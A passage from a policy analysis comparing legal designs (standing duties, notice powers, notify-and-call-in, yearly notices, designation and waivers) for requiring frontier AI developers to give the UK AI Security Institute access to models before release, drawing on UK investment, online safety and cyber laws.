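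A regulator with a notice power could ignore trivial updates and demand access only to significant ones, without defining a material change in advance. But it would need to hear about updates and act quickly. If it began the 58-day process of consultation, setup and testing when an update came out, the developer would have replaced that version before the testers finished, if not before they received it. Parliament could solve this by letting one notice cover every later version of a model for, say, six months.

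### A capability that nobody found before release

Some dangerous abilities appear only after outsiders have used a model for a while. Three months after a launch, a university team might connect a model to new software and find that it can now break into the control systems of a power station. If the developer gave AISI access before launch, as the law required, and has not changed the model since, a duty triggered only by releases and updates would not require it to give AISI access again.

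Parliament could also make the discovery a trigger. A developer that learned of a serious new capability would have to tell the regulator and restore access within a week. But this would work only if the developer knew about the discovery and agreed that it was serious. A developer that thought the university had exaggerated its results might not report them.

A notice power is better suited to this case. The regulator could send a draft notice the day after reading the university's paper, without showing that the developer had accepted the findings. AISI could already use the released model like any other customer, so the notice would mainly be useful for obtaining help from the developer's engineers and a version of the model without safeguards. The notice could not require the developer to hand over the university's software. If the model were open-weight, AISI could download it and start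 work without a notice.

The EU used its new powers fairly quickly after the incidents of summer 2026. By 29 August, less than four weeks after those powers began, the Commission had confirmed that its AI Office had sent requests for information to leading developers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The first request focused on systemic risk, and the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and dozens of others. This is good evidence that a regulator with discretion can respond to events within weeks. But the Commission asked for information, which is much easier to provide and process than a model, and by writing to so many companies it avoided having to choose between them.

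### A model that never leaves the company

A duty triggered by a planned release does not cover models that the developer never plans to release, and this gap could become important. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions described a debate about whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. The sources were anonymous and no company has announced such a policy, but given the report, it would be risky to assume that the most capable models will all eventually be released.

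An unreleased model can still do harm. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Even when a company releases a model, its staff may have been using it for months. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, so a duty to give access 30 days before release would not have covered about the first five months.

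SB 53 and the EU AI Act treat internal models differently. SB 53 expressly mentions them and requires the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Apollo Research says internal models are not obviously within the scope of the EU AI Act, though it identifies at least four readings of the Act that might include them. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but future incidents may not be.

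A British duty could use another trigger, such as the end of training or the first time employees used a model for ordinary work. "Ordinary work" would need a careful definition, because developers use models to write code and run experiments long before they have a finished product. A fixed schedule might be simpler. The law could require each developer to give AISI access every three months to the most capable model it was using, whether or not it planned to sell that model. OpenAI accepts that governments may not learn enough from tests triggered by release. It proposes periodic assessments by certified outside organisations, which would also cover highly capable internal models.

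The definition of release should also cover selling a service that relies on a model. Mills describes one possible future in which companies keep their best models to themselves and sell products that depend on them. A drug company, for example, might send in a chemistry problem and receive an answer without using the model directly. If the law treated that as internal use, a developer could earn billions of pounds from a model without owing anyone access to it.

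A regulator with a notice power wouldn't have to wait for a release, but it would still need a legal basis for its demand. If the Act covered only models "intended for release", a developer that was still deciding whether to release a model could reply that it had no such intention. The regulator would also find it hard to learn about internal models, since there would be no launch rumours and no customers to ask. Articles like Mills's might justify asking the companies what models they have, but wouldn't contain enough detail for the regulator to describe a particular model in a notice.

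Both designs have a further problem with jurisdiction. A model that Anthropic uses only in San Francisco may never enter the British market, so to reach it Parliament would have to impose the obligation on any company that sells another frontier model in Britain. Developers would then have to give AISI much more than they are known to give now. Reynolds's fear that companies might leave, or that Washington would object, is therefore more plausible for internal models than for those about to go on sale anyway.

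### Does discretion adapt better?

With notices, a regulator doesn't need a new law each time it wants to examine a different kind of model, which is an advantage in the case of the university's discovery. But the regulator can use its discretion only within the definitions in the law, and those can go out of date just as a duty can. The European Commission's power to evaluate models for systemic risk depends on the same classification as the AI Act's standing duties. DeepSeek's V3 was well below the 10²⁵ threshold, so the Commission would first have had to decide that it was as capable as the models above the threshold, which the AI Act allows. If a British Act relied on a number alone, the regulator couldn't serve a notice for such a model, however worried it was.

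If Parliament used a broad definition and let the regulator demand access to "any advanced AI model", the power would hardly ever go out of date, but companies couldn't tell whether it covered them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill creates similar uncertainty by leaving some definitions to future regulations.

The regulator also has to notice when a model changes. The EU unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that small can't both test models and follow every update from dozens of developers. AISI has more technical specialists, but it learns about unreleased models largely from the companies.

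Issuing a notice is faster than amending a standing duty, but this matters less when the regulator is slow to notice that models have changed. Suppose a regulator takes six months to realise that small models have become dangerous. If it then needs 28 days to consult a developer and set up access, AISI will get its first such model after about seven months. If ministers instead lower the threshold of a standing duty, with three months of consultation and ten weeks in Parliament, the new threshold will take effect after about eleven months. The notice gets AISI the first model about four months sooner, but the regulator would have to find each later model and decide whether to act, whereas the new threshold would cover every later small model in scope without another decision.

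The regulator, or the ministers who influence it, must also be willing to act. The Commission had the legal power to change its threshold but held back while governments and experts disagreed about the new one. A British regulator could similarly hesitate over an awkward notice, especially one that the White House opposed. During such a delay, an outdated standing duty would still give AISI access to models above the old threshold, whereas if the regulator sent no notices, AISI would have only the access developers chose to give it.

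## Designs that combine a duty with a notice power

An access law has to settle, for every release, how the regulator finds out about the model, whether the developer must give access, and on what terms. With a pure standing duty, Parliament decides these matters in advance, while with a pure notice power it leaves nearly all of them to the regulator. Parliament could also choose a design between the two, deciding some matters itself and leaving the rest to the regulator.

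British law combines duties with notice powers in other fields. Investors must tell the government about certain deals, and ministers choose which to examine. Ofcom must send a notice to every provider in certain categories, but chooses much of what it asks for. A cyber security bill would let regulators select a supplier once and then hold it to continuing duties. Parliament could also require access to every model and let the regulator waive the requirement for low-risk releases.

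### Notify first, then choose

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets the government examine investments that might threaten national security. Suppose an investor wants to buy 30% of a British company that works in artificial intelligence, one of 17 sensitive areas that ministers have defined in regulations. Going above 25% counts as gaining control, so the investor must notify the government before completing the deal. Officials can reject the notification if information is missing. Once they accept it, the minister has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment.

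The assessment lasts up to 30 more working days. The minister can add another 45, and more if the notifying party agrees, according to *UK FDI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case. The minister then clears the deal, attaches conditions or blocks it. A deal that needed approval and went ahead without it is void.

Outside the 17 areas, nobody has to notify, but the minister can call in a deal if they reasonably suspect it may put national security at risk. This power expires six months after the minister learns of the deal, and normally no later than five years after the deal itself. A buyer who doesn't want to wait that long can notify voluntarily and get an answer within the same 30 working days.

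Before using the call-in power, the minister must publish a statement on how they expect to use it. Either House of Parliament can reject the statement within 40 days. The current version, the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021: Statement for the purposes of section 3* (May 2024), lists three risk factors: what the target company does, who is buying it and how much control the buyer gains. In one example, the minister might call in a British investor's purchase of 49% of an AI start-up because the technology is so sensitive, even though the investor has no known ties to a hostile state. The government also promises not to use the power to promote any objective other than national security. The minister must take the statement into account, but it does not limit the power.

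In the year to March 2026 the government received 1,324 notifications, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Of these, 1,135 were mandatory, 147 were voluntary and 42 were late applications to validate deals already completed without approval. The government called in 54 of the 1,220 notified deals it reviewed, or 4.4%. It also called in six that nobody had notified, though White & Case puts that number at four. The government issued formal orders on nine deals, blocking one and setting conditions on the other eight.

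Officials took an average of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification, up from seven the year before. When the minister called in a deal notified this way, the call-in came a median of 29 working days after acceptance, one day short of the limit. Deals that ended in an order took a median of 122 working days, or more than five months, from notification to order.

An AI law on this pattern could apply the timetable suggested earlier to every developer above a computing threshold. Developers would notify the regulator 75 days before a launch, and the regulator would have 14 days to send a draft access notice. The regulator could also serve a notice on a developer below the threshold if it had reasonable grounds to think a model was dangerous, and a developer worried about receiving one could notify voluntarily. The three risk factors would translate fairly well into what the model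 can do, how well the developer protects it and how much control users gain over it, which is greatest when they can download the weights.

The power to call in deals outside the list is useful when the list goes out of date. In July 2025 ministers proposed adding acquisitions in the water sector to the list, according to the statement republished by Parallel Parliament (2025). A year later White & Case reported that the timing of the changes was still unconfirmed. Until the regulations change, the buyer of a water company may not have to notify anyone, but the minister can still call in the deal. An AI regulator with a similar power could demand access to a small but dangerous model while ministers were still consulting on a lower threshold.

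Parliament should not copy the rule that makes unapproved deals void. That would turn an access law into an approval requirement. It also would not work for a launch, because a court can treat a share sale as if it had never happened but can't do the same for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The regulator would have to rely on fines and on orders requiring the developer to hand over the model.

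The deadlines would also have to be tighter. The minister's 30 working days begin only when officials accept the form, and officials have no fixed deadline for accepting it. If an AI regulator took 11 working days to accept a notification and 29 more to decide, it would use about 56 of the 75 days. That would leave 19 days for consultation, setup and testing, which might take 58. The regulator's 14 days should therefore run from the day the notification arrives.

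Most buyers seem to obey the duty to notify, though nobody knows how many unreported deals officials miss. In the latest year, officials identified 42 possible cases in which buyers had completed a deal without the approval they needed, about one for every 27 mandatory notifications. White & Case reports that the government has never fined anyone for failing to notify, although the maximum fine is £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher. Buyers may comply because a void deal could cost them much more than a fine. An AI developer wouldn't face that risk, so an AI regulator would probably have to impose fines.

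### A yearly notice to every developer

Under section 77 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom must send every provider of a "relevant service" (a large online service in one of three categories) a yearly notice requiring it to publish a transparency report. Ofcom cannot exempt individual providers, but it chooses what each report must contain from lists in the Act, and it sets the format and deadlines. It must publish guidance on how it makes these choices and take that guidance into account.

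Section 77 came into force on 10 January 2024, but Ofcom had no provider to send a notice to for two and a half years, because a service belongs to a category only once Ofcom has put it on a register. The Act set no fixed date for this, requiring Ofcom only to act "as soon as reasonably practicable" after ministers had set the thresholds.

The register was due in summer 2025 but was delayed when the foundation behind Wikipedia challenged the thresholds in court, according to Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation*. The High Court dismissed the challenge on 11 August 2025, as Wikimedia UK (2025) reported. After studying the judgment, Ofcom decided to let services comment on its provisional decisions, according to its *Update on online safety implementation plans* (2025). It sent those decisions out in March 2026 and published the register in July. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services*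 places Wikipedia only on a list of services approaching the top category, and being on that list brings no extra duties.

Ofcom planned to start issuing draft notices once it had published the register, according to *Transparency*, its call for public views in spring 2026. Providers must publish their first reports by summer 2027, according to Mondaq's *Ofcom's roadmap for the Online Safety Act 2023*. That is about three and a half years after section 77 came into force. AISI has been evaluating about 15 models a year, so a two-and-a-half-year wait for a register of AI developers could leave some 37 models of the kind it tests not covered by the law.

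Parliament could prevent this by making the duty start automatically when a developer passes the threshold, so that the register would only record who was covered. It could also set a date for the first notices. A developer could still challenge the threshold in court, but the regulator would not have to wait for the result unless a judge ordered it to.

The AI version could oblige the regulator to send every registered developer a notice each January. The notice would require 30 days' access before each launch that year and set the technical terms, such as which safeguards to switch off and which updates count. It would have to cover the whole year, because if it required access only on 1 February, a developer that finished a model in March could launch it untested.

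The regulator could update the terms every January without asking ministers or Parliament. If it learned in 2027 that a model's tools mattered more than its training, then from 2028 it could demand access to models with their tools attached. It could still treat companies unequally by asking one for a week's access through an API and another for its weights. Parliament could limit this by requiring the regulator to apply the same basic terms to every company and publish its reasons for any extra demands.

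Ofcom's register lists ChatGPT Search as a large search engine, but Ofcom noted that the listing does not extend the extra duties to everything ChatGPT does. An AI law would need to specify whether registration covers a developer, a model or a product. If it covered only a named product, a company could launch its next model under a different name and avoid the duties until the regulator updated the register.

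Ofcom's list of services approaching the top category would be worth copying. It includes services with at least 75% of the required number of users. If the AI threshold were 10²⁶ operations, the equivalent list would cover any developer that had trained a model with at least 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. These developers would not have to provide access, but the regulator would know which companies might soon join the register.

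### Choosing a company once

As introduced, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) combines general duties with individual selection. It would extend existing cyber rules to everyone who provides certain services, such as data centres and managed IT. It would also allow individual companies to be designated as critical suppliers to organisations that the rules already cover.

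In an example from a UK government factsheet, a ransomware attack on a supplier disrupts rail ticketing and delays prescription orders for thousands of people. If a regulator had designated the supplier beforehand, the supplier might have had to strengthen its defences, manage risks in its own supply chain and report serious incidents early. These duties are illustrative, and ministers will set the real ones in secondary legislation after a consultation. Compliance Hub (2026) expects the bill to have little practical effect until about 2028, so nobody yet knows how well this kind of designation works.

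For frontier AI, a regulator could designate a developer whose models might do serious harm. The developer would then have to provide access 30 days before every launch until the regulator lifted the designation. The law wouldn't need a computing threshold, so the duty could also cover a company that trained dangerous models with little compute. Designation would go further than the bill's AI agent clause, which, on Smith's reading, applies only if an essential service uses the developer's model.

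Designation would greatly reduce the number of decisions. With five leading labs and 40 releases a year, a regulator using notices would have to consider all 40 releases, while one using designation could make five decisions and review them every few years. Companies would have fewer occasions to lobby. But each decision would matter much more to the company, which would have good reason to challenge it in court. The regulator should let the company respond before designating it and explain its choice, as the Supreme Court expected of the Treasury in the Bank Mellat case.

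Because designation applies to companies, it can cover too many models. Unless the law excluded minor releases, a designated developer would have to give access to a slightly cheaper version of an existing chatbot as well as to a much more capable successor. The developer might also stay designated after it had stopped building frontier models. Under the Online Safety Act, a provider can ask Ofcom to remove its service from the register when circumstances change, and a designated AI developer would need a similar right.

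### A duty with waivers

A duty to provide access could cover every model above a threshold, with exceptions for releases that pose little risk. Parliament or ministers could write some exceptions in advance for whole classes of release, and the regulator could grant others when developers apply.

The closest thing to a class waiver in the National Security and Investment Act is a power to exempt buyers with particular characteristics from mandatory notification. White & Case expects forthcoming legislation to exempt internal restructures, such as moving a subsidiary within a group. A company may have to notify the government of such a move even if the same people remain in control of the business.

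A similar exemption for AI could cover modified versions of a model that AISI had already tested, provided that the developer had not weakened the safeguards, added tools or made the model materially more capable. The start-up that adapts an open-weight model for accountants could then launch without another round of access if AISI had tested the original.

Individual waivers would save money only if the regulator granted enough of them. Suppose, as in the earlier cost comparison, that giving access costs a developer £0.3 million per release, and that applying for a waiver costs £0.05 million. If developers apply for every release and the regulator waives a share w, the average cost per release in millions of pounds is

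0.05 + 0.3 × (1 − w).

This is below £0.3 million when w is more than one-sixth (about 17%). If half of 40 releases were waived, developers would spend £8 million instead of £12 million. Class waivers would cost even less because nobody would have to apply.

Waivers also change what happens when the regulator fails to act. An overworked or timid regulator receives no models under a notice power, whereas under a duty with waivers it still receives the model if it ignores an application, because the duty stands until the regulator lifts it. This protects the public better, but a developer with a harmless model could spend £0.3 million on access only because nobody had read its application. A ten-day deadline for decisions would help, as long as missing it did not count as granting the waiver.

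The main danger is that the regulator would waive access to a model it should have tested. It would rely largely on what the developer had told it, and in the earlier testing example nobody had disclosed the dangerous capabilities. The regulator could ask for a day's access to run an automated check before deciding, which would make waivers safer but reduce the savings. For open-weight models, at least the original should need a full test.

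A regulator could also grant a waiver for the wrong reasons, such as because the company was building a data centre. Parliament could make that unlawful by allowing waivers only on grounds of the release's risk. It could also require the regulator to publish each waiver, with reasons, after launch, so that the company's rivals would at least know about it.

### The same release under all four designs

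Suppose a new company that has never worked with AISI trains its first frontier model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Training ends on 1 March and the company plans to launch on 1 June. The model can break into the control systems of power stations, but neither the company nor the regulator knows this. The computing threshold, in designs that have one, is 10²⁶ operations, and AISI needs 30 days for its tests.

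Under notification and call-in, the company must notify the regulator by 18 March, and the regulator must send any draft notice by 1 April. After 14 days for the company's response and 14 for setup, AISI can begin testing on 29 April and finish on 29 May. Under a universal duty with no waiver, access begins on 2 May.

Yearly notices and designation both require the regulator to list the company first. Ofcom took about four months to move from provisional decisions to a published register. If the AI regulator took as long and began on the day training ended, it would list the company on 1 July, a month after the launch. To list it by 2 May, the regulator would have had to begin on 2 January, before the model was finished.

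| Design | Access to the new company's model | Access if an established developer had trained it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification and call-in | From 29 April, if the regulator serves a notice | The same |
| Yearly notice | None before launch | From 2 May |
| Designation | None before launch | From 2 May, if already designated |
| Duty with waivers | From 2 May, unless waived | The same |

Notification tells the regulator about models that it could miss under a pure notice power, but the regulator still has to choose which ones to test. If it has staff for only 12 tests and considers a newcomer unimportant, the newcomer's model launches untested without anyone breaking the law. The company also has to wait until 1 April to find out whether it will receive a notice, though this is far better than waiting until launch day.

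A yearly notice stops the regulator from exempting a registered developer, and keeps the technical terms more up to date than an Act could. This design still has the fixed threshold of a standing duty, and may give the regulator more models than it can test. The new company avoids the duty only because registration is slow. If the duty applied automatically at the threshold, with standard terms until the first individual notice, the company would have to give access from 2 May like everyone else.

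Designation removes the fixed threshold and gives a designated developer nearly as much certainty as a standing duty. Like the notice power, it depends on what the regulator knows, but the regulator has to discover each company only once. If it missed the first model, it could designate the company in July and receive the second one on time. Designation would come too late, however, if someone had already used the first model to attack a power station.

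A duty with waivers keeps the main advantage of a universal duty, which is that a new company must provide access even if the regulator has never heard of it. It also avoids much of the wasted work on harmless releases. However, it does not cover dangerous models below the threshold, and it brings back the regulator's discretion, since the regulator decides when to grant waivers. A first model from an unknown company should not qualify for a waiver.

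Suppose that in July the company releases a cheaper version for accountants, with the same safeguards and no new abilities. Under notification and call-in, it submits a form and probably hears nothing more. Under a yearly notice, whether it owes access depends on which updates the notice covers. Under designation, it must give access again unless the law excludes minor releases. A class waiver would let it launch at once if AISI had tested the original.

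The designs would also have led to different responses to the White House's request in September 2026. A 75-day notification rule would have required OpenAI and Anthropic to notify the regulator by 9 July of the models they launched on 22 September, and the regulator to decide on a draft notice by 23 July. That was two months before Politico reported the request, so the regulator might have acted before any dispute began. But once the White House knew the timetable, it could have asked earlier, while the British regulator was still deciding.

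A yearly notice sent in January, or an existing designation, would have put the companies under a legal duty before the request came. British officials could have ended that duty only by withdrawing the notice or the designation. If waivers were limited to low-risk releases, the regulator could not lawfully have excused the companies merely because Washington wanted to test the models first.
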